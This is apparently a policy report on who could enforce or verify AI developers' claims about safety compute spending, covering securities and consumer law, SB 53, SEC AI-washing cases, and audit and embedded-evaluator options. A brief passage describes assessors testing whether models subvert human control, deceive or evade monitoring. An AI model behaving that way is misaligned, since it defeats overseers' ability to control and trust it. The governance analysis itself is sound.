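SpaceX warned in its amended prospectus of 1 June 2026 that it had found deficiencies in its controls, though it did not identify any of them as a material weakness. It also said that it lacked comprehensive documentation of its controls and had not yet tested them to the standard of Section 404, so it could not rule out a material weakness. The company was updating its procedures and automating some of them.

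Many companies have similar gaps when they list, because private companies do not have to assess their controls in this way, and their lawyers have every reason to warn investors. But the gaps at SpaceX mean that outsiders know very little about the quality of its records, including those it took over with xAI. They cannot infer that quality from PwC's clean opinion on the accounts for 2023 to 2025, because an auditor can make up for poor controls by examining more transactions.

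Published commentary does not make clear whether Anthropic disclosed a material weakness before its listing. If either company reports a weakness in how it divides compute costs between research and serving customers, that would cast doubt on the total used to calculate any safety share, but a weakness in accounting for convertible notes would not.

### What private developers are spared

OpenAI has none of these duties while it remains private. Its managers do not have to publish an assessment of its controls, and its chief executive does not certify quarterly reports to the SEC. Linford & Co, an American audit firm, notes that the law does not require private companies to have integrated audits. If a lender or investor insists on one, the auditor follows SAS 130, a standard from the AICPA.

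In an ordinary audit of a private company, the auditor still has to understand the controls relevant to the accounts and tell the directors in writing about any material weakness it notices. It does not have to search for weaknesses, and the company can keep the auditor's letter private. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 therefore came without any public statement from its managers or auditor about the controls behind the figures.

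If OpenAI listed in 2027, its managers would first have to report on ICFR in the annual report for 2028. Its auditor's opinion on ICFR would be due in the same report under the current rules, but probably not until the report for 2032 under the SEC's proposal.

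## Who can act if a safety spending claim is false?

A developer that publishes a false safety figure can break the law even if no auditor has looked at the figure. Securities law, consumer law, Delaware company law and a California statute on AI all limit what a developer may say about itself, and they give different people the power to act. To see what each law covers, suppose one developer states, "We spent 6% of research compute on safety last quarter," when the true share was 3%, and another announces, "We will devote 20% to safety," and then devotes only 5%.

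No regulator, prosecutor or investor appears to have brought a case over an AI developer's claim about safety spending. The best guides to who could act are therefore the wording of the laws and the cases about other kinds of claim.

### Securities fraud

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The statement does not have to be in an SEC filing. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, includes the truck maker Nikola. According to the SEC, Nikola's founder misled investors through tweets, media appearances and a video of a prototype that was actually rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle. A blog post about compute could also fall under the rule if it mattered to investors. The rule also applies when a private company sells shares,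 so OpenAI is not exempt.

Investors who sued over the 6% claim would have to prove that it was false and material, that the company knew or recklessly ignored that it was false, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it. Loss may be the hardest to prove, because the share price would have to fall when the truth came out, and the market might not react to news that safety's share of research compute was 3%.

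Investors would also need to know most of what happened before they could see the compute logs. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, their complaint must state specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, and the judge normally halts the exchange of evidence until the case survives a motion to dismiss.

The SEC is better placed to act than private investors because it can subpoena records during an investigation and does not have to prove that anyone relied on the claim or lost money. When a company is selling shares, the SEC can bring some charges based on negligence alone.

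### Facts, promises and vague praise

The 6% claim describes the past, so it is a statement of fact, but its truth may depend on whether work that also makes models more capable counts as safety. If the company counted such work to reach 6%, an investor would have to argue that it misled people by not explaining what it had counted. *Omnicare* (2015) gives that argument some support, because the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion.

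The 20% claim is a promise. Plans change, so breaking a promise is not fraud unless the company never meant to keep it. In *Wharf v. United International* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company violated securities law by selling an option to buy shares while secretly intending not to honor it. To use that precedent, an investor would need evidence of the company's intent when it made the promise, such as a budget approved a week before the announcement that gave safety 5%.

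The 1995 act also protects forward-looking statements from private lawsuits. A company is not liable for a plan or forecast if it labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company actually knew it was false. A listed developer that wrote "we plan to devote 20% to safety, but a shortage of chips could prevent this" would be well protected.

This protection does not cover initial public offerings, statements in the accounts, or companies that do not yet report to the SEC. Anthropic could not have relied on it for a pledge in its November 2026 prospectus, and OpenAI cannot rely on it while it remains private. However, courts also give weight to specific warnings under an older, judge-made doctrine, so a carefully qualified pledge would still be hard to challenge in court.

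The SEC has charged an AI company with negligence, not deliberate fraud, over revenue projections that the agency alleged had no reasonable basis. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), GenesisAI used projections as high as $250 million to raise more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people for an online marketplace for AI models. A developer that raised money on a 20% pledge without any plan to supply the chips could face a similar charge, though the SEC would have to show that the pledge mattered to investors.

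Vague claims about safety carry the least legal risk. Courts usually dismiss a sentence such as "safety is our highest priority" as puffery, meaning talk so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. However, after an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's assurances about safety and its published accident rates. The judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

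### The company's liability for its prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act makes an auditor liable only for the part of a registration statement that it certified, but the company is liable for all of it. Buyers do not have to prove that the company knew a statement was false, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it investigated carefully. If an engineer's honest mistake put a false 6% claim in a prospectus, the company could still be liable, provided the figure was material.

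The amount an investor can claim depends on the share price. Someone who bought at $80 in the offering and still held the shares at $70 when she sued could claim up to $10 a share. The company would owe less, or nothing, if it proved that the price had fallen for reasons other than the false claim, and a volatile AI stock could fall for many such reasons.

Section 11 works poorly for long-term promises. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the false statement, and no later than three years after the offering. If a prospectus promised 20% over four years, as OpenAI's blog post did in 2023, the right to sue would expire before the four years ended.

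### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC could therefore demand the calculation behind the 6% claim, and it would not have to prove that anyone lied.

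The FTC would have to show that safety spending matters to customers. Some people may choose a chatbot because they think its maker is more responsible, but the connection to customers' choices is weaker than in the cases the agency usually brings. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) counts at least 12 FTC cases since 2024 over deceptive marketing of AI, and none is known to concern safety spending. Penalties are also limited, because a first case often ends in an order to stop, and large fines usually come only if the company breaks the order.

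A broken promise can be deceptive too. The FTC has often acted against companies that broke privacy policies covering their customers' data. A promise to use 20% of computing power for safety differs because it concerns chips that customers never see, and the agency would probably need evidence that the company had no real plan to keep it.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them. The closest precedent is from California, where a resident, Marc Kasky, sued Nike in 1998 over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of which appeared in press releases and letters to universities. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which false advertising law covers, and the parties later settled. A developer's blog post about its safety research is arguably similar. Since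 2004, however, private plaintiffs in California have had to show that they lost money or property, so a customer would have to argue that she paid for a subscription because of the company's claim about safety spending.

### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's main business became one in October 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but does not tell them how much to spend on that purpose. Directors generally meet this duty if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and some people of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors who gave safety 3% of research compute, or cut a promised 20% to 5%, would probably meet it.

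Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public cannot enforce it even if the company's models harm them. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, or about $17 billion of stock at the roughly $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic estimated two days before trading began, $2 million would have bought about 26,000 to 29,000 shares.

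A plaintiff would have a more promising claim if directors lied to shareholders. Delaware directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duties, regardless of how they balance the company's interests. A public benefit corporation must also give its shareholders periodic reports that include objective facts about its progress, so directors would find it hard to defend reporting a 6% figure they knew was false.

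Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect the company's records before they sue. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers that directors received. A board paper with the 3% figure might qualify, but the compute logs probably would not.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act more directly. It elects a majority of the board and can generally remove those directors without proving anything in court. Mowshowitz doubts that it would act as a safety watchdog. He thinks it looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body," and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

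### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

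Whether the law covers the 6% claim depends on what the developer means by safety. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It would probably cover a false claim to spend 6% on preventing such incidents. It is less certain to cover a claim about "safety research" in general, because that can include work on rude or inaccurate answers. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would excuse many honest errors and perhaps some broad definitions of safety.

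The 20% claim could become binding under SB 53 if the developer put it in its safety framework. A large developer must follow its own framework and can be penalized if it doesn't, regardless of its intent when writing it. It could still drop the pledge by revising the framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. A pledge made only in a blog post does not create this duty.

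Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while debating the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over a false statement yet.

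New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly lets the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not yet support a case over either claim.

### The SEC's cases over exaggerated AI claims

Since 2024 the SEC has brought a series of cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does or how much the company uses AI. The table covers the main ones. Some are settlements in which the company admitted nothing, and others began as allegations in court.

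| Company | SEC action | Money involved | Alleged false claim | First known doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | March 2024 | $225,000 penalty | It used AI to predict which companies would succeed | SEC examiners |
| Global Predictions | March 2024 | $175,000 penalty | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Unclear |
| Joonko | June 2024 | $21 million from investors | Its clients, revenue and job candidates | An investor |
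| Kubient | September 2024 | About $33 million from two share sales | It had tested its AI on customers' data | An employee |
| Rimar Capital | October 2024 | $310,000 in penalties | It used AI for automated trading | Unclear |
| Presto Automation | January 2025 | No penalty | Its AI took restaurant orders without human help | Unclear |
| Nate | April 2025 | More than $40 million from investors | Its AI completed online purchases without people | A news article |
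| GenesisAI | August 2026 | About $109,000 in payments by its founder | Its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand | Unclear |

The cases against Delphia and Global Predictions are useful precedents for claims made in blog posts, because they rested partly on statements on the firms' websites and social media, according to CFO Brew (2024). The Nate case may test the law further. Quinn Emanuel describes it as the first AI disclosure case heading toward trial instead of settlement. The SEC and federal prosecutors allege that contractors in a Philippine call center placed customers' orders by hand. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty.

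More recent cases have less to do with how AI works. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged officers of an AI automation company with misleading people about its finances. Romero (2026) reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that the SEC sued over a nonexistent AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

No auditor is known to have been the first to uncover any of these false claims. The closest case is Kubient, where the problem became public when the company's outside auditors resigned and it said it would restate its accounts (Lee, Riely and Zheng, 2024, *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges*), but an employee had found the problem long before.

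Kubient sold software that was supposed to detect fraud in online advertising. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), it recorded $1.3 million of revenue for scanning two customers' data, though it never received the data. That was about 95% of its revenue at the time of its listing. When the finance chief needed evidence for the auditor, the chairman, Paul Roberts, had staff make up the test reports. The finance chief noticed that the amount of data in them didn't match the invoices, changed the numbers with Roberts's agreement, and sent the reports to the auditor.

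On 22 December 2020, an employee who had helped build the software found that the data belonged to other customers and told the head of the audit committee, but nobody told the auditor. The registration for Kubient's second share sale took effect the same day. Roberts later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

Kubient's auditor received evidence about the AI tests only because revenue depended on them, and the evidence was fake. If a company gave a false figure for the share of its spending that goes to safety, its auditor would not even ask for evidence, because no revenue depends on that figure.

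### What an auditor must do about an illegal act

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act covers auditors of listed companies that come across signs of illegal conduct. The auditor must:

1. Decide whether an illegal act is likely to have happened and consider its effect on the accounts, including possible fines and damages.
2. Tell managers and the audit committee, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
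3. Report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it properly, and this failure would justify a changed audit opinion or a resignation.

A board that receives such a report must notify the SEC within one business day. If the auditor does not get a copy of the notice in that time, it must send the SEC its report, even if it resigns.

If an auditor came across evidence that a company's safety spending was 3% while executives were telling investors it was 6%, the auditor would have to report the possible fraud to the audit committee. The SEC would hear about it only if the effect on the accounts was material. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would be far too small to be material at Anthropic, where even the lowest rough threshold based on its nine-month figures was $63 million. A likely shareholder settlement of several hundred million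 dollars could be material.

For the 20% claim, the auditor would need to find signs that the company never intended to keep its promise, since a shortfall alone is not illegal. Section 10A does not require the auditor to search for illegal acts of either kind. It requires procedures to detect illegal acts that have a direct and material effect on amounts in the accounts, and a false safety share has no direct effect on those amounts.

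### Whether the threat of liability is enough

Dozens of people at a large developer may know roughly how many chips the safety teams get, and any of them could expose an invented number. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. The SEC also pays for tips. It awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), and two-thirds of its standalone cases charged at least one individual. Executives therefore have personal reasons to be careful with a precise figure.

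Companies seem aware of the danger. Lansing quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns investors that regulators have cited its own disclosures to justify examining it more closely, and may do so again. Anthropic also added caveats to its 6% estimate, as a company worried about liability would, though careful researchers would have done the same. But a company can avoid liability more easily by publishing no figure, and most developers have published none, which is weak evidence that the law makes safety figures accurate.

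The opposing argument is that regulators and investors seldom have enough evidence to start a case. SEC examiners could question Delphia because it was an investment adviser, and advisers must be able to substantiate the factual claims in their advertising when the SEC asks. AI developers have no such general duty. Nate's orders passed through contractors who could see that people were doing the work, and Joonko's investors could ask about its clients. Outsiders have no comparable evidence of what share of an AI company's spending goes to safety.

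OpenAI's 20% pledge is the closest thing to a test case. Kahn reported a shortfall and senators asked questions, but no enforcement action is known to have followed. Part of the problem is that the pledge was loose enough that OpenAI may not have broken it.

The SEC also has fewer people to pursue such cases. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement staff over two years. Its enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that enforcement director David Woodcock said in October 2026 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. But the review was motivated by concern about a possible financial bubble, and Woodcock named no company and did not mention safety spending.

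In older industries, false safety claims have often come to light only after people died. In 2022, the SEC charged the mining company Vale with misleading investors about the safety of its dams, three years after one collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. After a serious AI accident, investigators might similarly examine a developer's compute logs, but knowing the correct percentage spent on safety would be of little use by then.

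Liability probably deters a developer from inventing a number that many employees know is false. A broad definition of safety is the more likely way for a figure to mislead, and liability deters that much less, because even a plaintiff who had every log would have to prove that the definition was unreasonable or hidden.

The FTC can order companies to file special reports on their business practices without evidence of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and three other companies about companion chatbots. It could use the same power to ask developers how they calculate their safety spending, though it does not appear to have done so.

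## What would bring a safety spending figure within an auditor's work?

An auditor would have to test a developer's safety spending if the developer reported it in the notes to its accounts. A developer could also hire an accountant to check the figure separately, or let outside AI researchers examine its records. Any developer could do these things voluntarily now. Requiring disclosure in the notes would take a new accounting rule, and requiring either of the other checks would take a law or a contract.

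### Charities already report spending by purpose

US GAAP requires a nonprofit to break down its expenses both by type, such as salaries and rent, and by function, which covers management, fundraising, and the programs it exists to run. If a charity pays a researcher $200,000 and she spends 60% of her time on its AI safety program and 40% on fundraising, it should report $120,000 under the program and $80,000 under fundraising. Its auditor can test this split against her time records, because a wrong split is an error in the accounts.

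Charities have a motive to exaggerate their program spending, since donors dislike paying for overheads. The Financial Accounting Standards Board therefore has a rule for activities with two purposes, such as a letter that explains how to prevent a disease and also asks for money. The charity can count part of the cost as program spending only if the letter passes tests of purpose, audience and content. If it fails any of them, the charity generally has to report the whole cost as fundraising. A similar rule for AI developers could classify research that makes a model both safer and more capable as ordinary research unless it passed stated tests.

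The OpenAI Foundation may soon have an audited figure for safety spending. In October 2025 it said it would commit $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. If it reports AI resilience as a separate program, its auditor will have to cover that spending. The total would probably exclude safety research by OpenAI's own staff, and the public may not see the audited figure. For years OpenAI's nonprofit said in its tax filings that people could ask for its financial statements, but when Wired asked in late 2023, it supplied only a statement that omitted most of OpenAI's operations.

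Charity rules would also not require a developer to separate safety from other research. A charity defines its own programs, and one that does only AI research could reasonably report a single research program.

### Whether IFRS 18 would cover a safety total

Another precedent comes from IFRS, the accounting rules that listed companies use in most countries outside the United States. A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. Companies that advertise their own versions of profit, such as "adjusted operating profit", in press releases and investor presentations will have to explain those measures in a note to their accounts. The note must show, item by item, how each measure differs from the nearest official profit figure, and the auditor has to audit it.

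IFRS 18 brings some numbers that a company publishes elsewhere into the audit, but only subtotals of income and expenses that communicate management's view of the whole company's financial performance. A safety total of $600 million includes only expenses, so it doesn't qualify. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute doesn't qualify either, because it is a ratio of chip hours. Sam Altman's promise on X would be excluded whatever it measured, because IFRS 18 doesn't count social media posts as public communications for this purpose.

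A developer could bring its safety spending into the note by reporting a profit measure that excludes it. Suppose it made an operating profit of $1 billion after spending $600 million on safety research, and told investors that its "operating profit before safety research" was $1.6 billion. It would have to list the $600 million in the note as the difference between the two profits, and the auditor would have to test that figure. The company would still use its own definition of safety research, and would have to state in the note that other companies' measures with similar names may not be comparable.

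The IFRS rule would affect few leading developers in any case. Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all use US GAAP, which has no equivalent rule. Tencent, the Chinese developer of the Hunyuan models, is one of the few large developers that report under IFRS.

### A safety figure in an American company's notes

An existing American rule could bring a safety spending total within an auditor's work, even though it doesn't mention safety. Starting with their 2024 annual reports, listed companies must disclose significant expenses that they include in a business segment's profit figure and regularly report to their chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive. The rule also applies to companies with only one segment, and covers amounts the chief executive could easily calculate from the regular reports.

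If a developer's chief executive received a monthly report that split research costs between safety and other work, the company would have to consider whether its safety spending was significant enough to disclose. A report that gave only safety's share of GPU-hours might not trigger the rule, because hours on different chips have different costs. No developer appears to have disclosed safety spending this way, and a company could avoid doing so by leaving the category out of the chief executive's reports.

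The board could also write a rule specifically for AI developers, or the SEC or Congress could require one. An existing rule will require listed companies, from 2027, to break down expenses such as research and development in the notes to their financial statements. None of the required categories, which include employee pay and depreciation, shows what the research was for.

A developer could voluntarily add a note to its accounts stating that its $20 billion of research compute included $1.2 billion for safety, and defining "safety". If the true amount were $600 million, the note would be wrong by $600 million, which an auditor with a materiality threshold of $250 million would have to treat as material. The log tag that separates safety jobs from other research would also become part of the company's controls over financial reporting. The auditor would still give one opinion on the accounts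 as a whole, so a $100 million error in the safety figure might go uncorrected unless the auditor set a lower threshold for that note.

### Hiring an accountant to check the figure separately

An accountant can examine a company's claim about the share of its spending that goes to safety, even if that figure appears nowhere in the accounts. The IAASB has standards for three levels of this work, and the AICPA has close American equivalents. The company's own auditor could do the work with the audit committee's approval.

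The lightest of the three options is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, under International Standard on Related Services 4400. The accountant carries out specific steps that the client has agreed to and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The other two are assurance engagements under International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000. For limited assurance, the practitioner relies mostly on questions and comparisons. For reasonable assurance, the level an audit gives, the practitioner tests the records much more thoroughly. The wording of the result depends on the type of engagement, as these invented examples for the 6% figure show.

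| Engagement | Sentence about the safety share |
|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We added up the hours in the job log and found that jobs with the safety tag used 6% of research compute." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 6% is materially misstated under the company's definition." |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the company calculated the 6%, in all material respects, in accordance with its definition." |

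Any of this work needs an agreed definition of safety spending.

The sentence from the agreed-upon procedures could be true even if the company's real safety share was 3%. If half of the hours tagged as safety were really spent on commercial research, the tagged hours would still add up to 6%. An accountant should decline an engagement if they have reason to think the agreed steps don't suit their purpose, but a reader still has to check what the steps were.

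The accountant would expose this company by also picking 20 jobs with the safety tag, giving larger jobs a proportionally larger chance of selection, and having an AI researcher examine each one. With half of the tagged compute mislabelled, the chance that all 20 jobs were genuine would be one half to the 20th power, or about one in a million. A small exaggeration is harder to catch. If only 5% of the tagged compute were mislabelled, making the true share 5.7%, a sample of 20 would miss it about 36% of the time.

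Sampling the tagged jobs does not show whether the log includes all the research. To check that, the practitioner would have to compare the log with another record, such as bills showing how many chips the company was paying for, which the financial auditor may already have tested.

Lenders and investors could make this work a condition of funding, and legislators could require it. California's 2023 climate disclosure law requires assurance for another figure that is not in dollars, large companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The companies must obtain limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030. A California AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with its safety rules, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, has no such requirement.

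### METR's access to Anthropic

Accountants would need help deciding whether a job was safety research, and other AI researchers are best able to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have workspace and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance and decides what falls into them.

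Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they based their review for METR solely on Anthropic's internal report and that the company had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions to the review.

Compute shares seem to be within the evaluators' remit. In its September post, Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would "monitor key metrics such as the ones in this piece", which include the division of compute. The October announcement gives compute as an example of information that evaluators may see but is too commercially sensitive to publish. Neither statement commits METR to recalculating the 6% or publishing the result.

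METR's first reports under closer access were about subjects other than safety spending. One drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold. METR was willing to disagree publicly with the company that gave it access, which is some reason to expect that it would also disclose an error in the company's stated safety share.

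Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Its current evaluators are there at its invitation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, is a pledge by companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei has since outlined possible legislation that would include both auditing and embedded evaluators.

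### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will study the behavior of models and the systems for controlling them:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.
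- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and intends to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

None of these assignments covers how compute is divided, so nobody in the program is responsible for checking whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge.

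The assessors would also struggle to do that job unasked. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If a researcher mentioned that safety teams were getting 5% of the compute, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing that figure.

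Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad the pilot exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that an outside auditor verify how each AI developer divides its compute. The auditor would check totals that the developer would publish, perhaps every two weeks, from its log of compute use. The proposal is meant to let companies prove that they have slowed AI development, but a verified figure for the share of compute used for safety would be a useful by-product.

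The published report would cover all of a company's compute. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, research that improves capabilities uses 64% of it, other research 4%, and programs that screen for misuse another 4%. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. A reader could calculate several safety shares from these figures. The non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68), and counting the screening programs as safety would bring the share to 8% of all compute. A full breakdown would make it harder for the company to choose the most flattering denominator.

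Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. To help readers judge how companies classify their projects, they suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the non-capabilities compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project.

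The paper suggests that the basic version would not withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. How useful this would be depends on what the error is measured against. If it means 6% of the reported number, a reported 4% share could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 4.2%. If it means six percentage points of all compute, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The larger error would matter much less for the paper's own purpose. In its example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and an error of six points either way would not hide that change.

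The 6% is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and Dean and Larsen write that they are not very confident in any given detail. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the general case for the idea and would ideally have governments support the auditors. He divides their task into checking that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and checking that there is no other computing they can't see. A financial auditor's search for unrecorded contracts and bills already helps with the second check.

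Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it somewhere that carries more serious liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. The move would raise the penalty for lying, but the financial auditor would have to test the figure only if it went into the notes to the financial statements.

### How the options compare

| Option | What would have to change | Who could require it | Confidence in a safety share |
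|---|---|---|---|
| Note to the accounts | The company adds a note and controls its safety records like its financial ones | Accounting standard-setters, the SEC or Congress | High for large errors in a dollar figure; no separate opinion on it |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The company and an accountant agree on the steps | Lenders, investors or legislators | Depends entirely on the steps |
| Limited assurance | The company publishes its definition and opens its logs | The same | Moderate |
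| Reasonable assurance | The same, with records good enough for thorough testing | The same | High, under the stated definition |
| Embedded evaluators | The company puts compute shares in their assignment and lets them publish the result | Legislators; voluntary at present | Good on what counts as safety; less certain on whether the records are complete |
| Audited compute disclosures | The company logs and sorts all its compute | Legislators; voluntary at present | Untested |

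If the figure is a share of compute, the best option is probably a reasonable assurance engagement with AI researchers on the team. Accountants know how to test whether a log of computing jobs is complete, and researchers can tell whether a job in it was safety work. ISAE 3000 already allows a practitioner to use outside experts. A note to the accounts would carry heavier legal liability, but it suits amounts of money better than GPU-hours.

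### Objections and replies

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn the price of a $10 million engagement in less than an hour and a half. The more serious burden is the time engineers would spend labeling jobs consistently and explaining them to outsiders. That burden would be heavier for small developers, but a law could exempt them, as SB 53 does for some of its duties.

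Companies can also object that compute figures would help their competitors. Anthropic made this argument to METR, whose report on the pace of Anthropic's research had to leave out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A safety share should need less secrecy, because an accountant can confirm a percentage without revealing the number of chips behind it, and Anthropic has already published one such percentage. A dollar amount in the notes would reveal more, since anyone who knew the safety share could use it to estimate the whole research budget.

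A check can also give false comfort if the checker is too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the independence rules for auditors, because some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That problem is hard to fix without legislation. METR's funding compares well with that of audit firms, whose clients pay them. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani report, though companies do give it access to their models.

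Readers might also take a verified 6% to mean that the company is safe, or that 6% is enough. No accountant could give an opinion on either claim, and the report on the figure could include a statement of that limit. Transluce's plan to publish the conditions of its work at OpenAI is a good model for describing what a check did not cover.

The most serious objection is that companies would relabel ordinary research as safety once people began to watch the number. Random samples of projects and a strict rule for mixed work would help. So would a rule like the one in IFRS 18, which requires a company that changes how it calculates one of its profit measures to explain the change and normally restate the previous year's figure. A developer that raised its safety share from 3% to 6% only by widening its definition would then have to restate last year's share as 6% too.

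Under these rules, a company could still raise its percentage by running large safety experiments of little value. The experiments would be real and correctly labeled, so an accountant would have to confirm the figure. Descriptions of the projects would at least give other researchers a chance to see that the work was poor.
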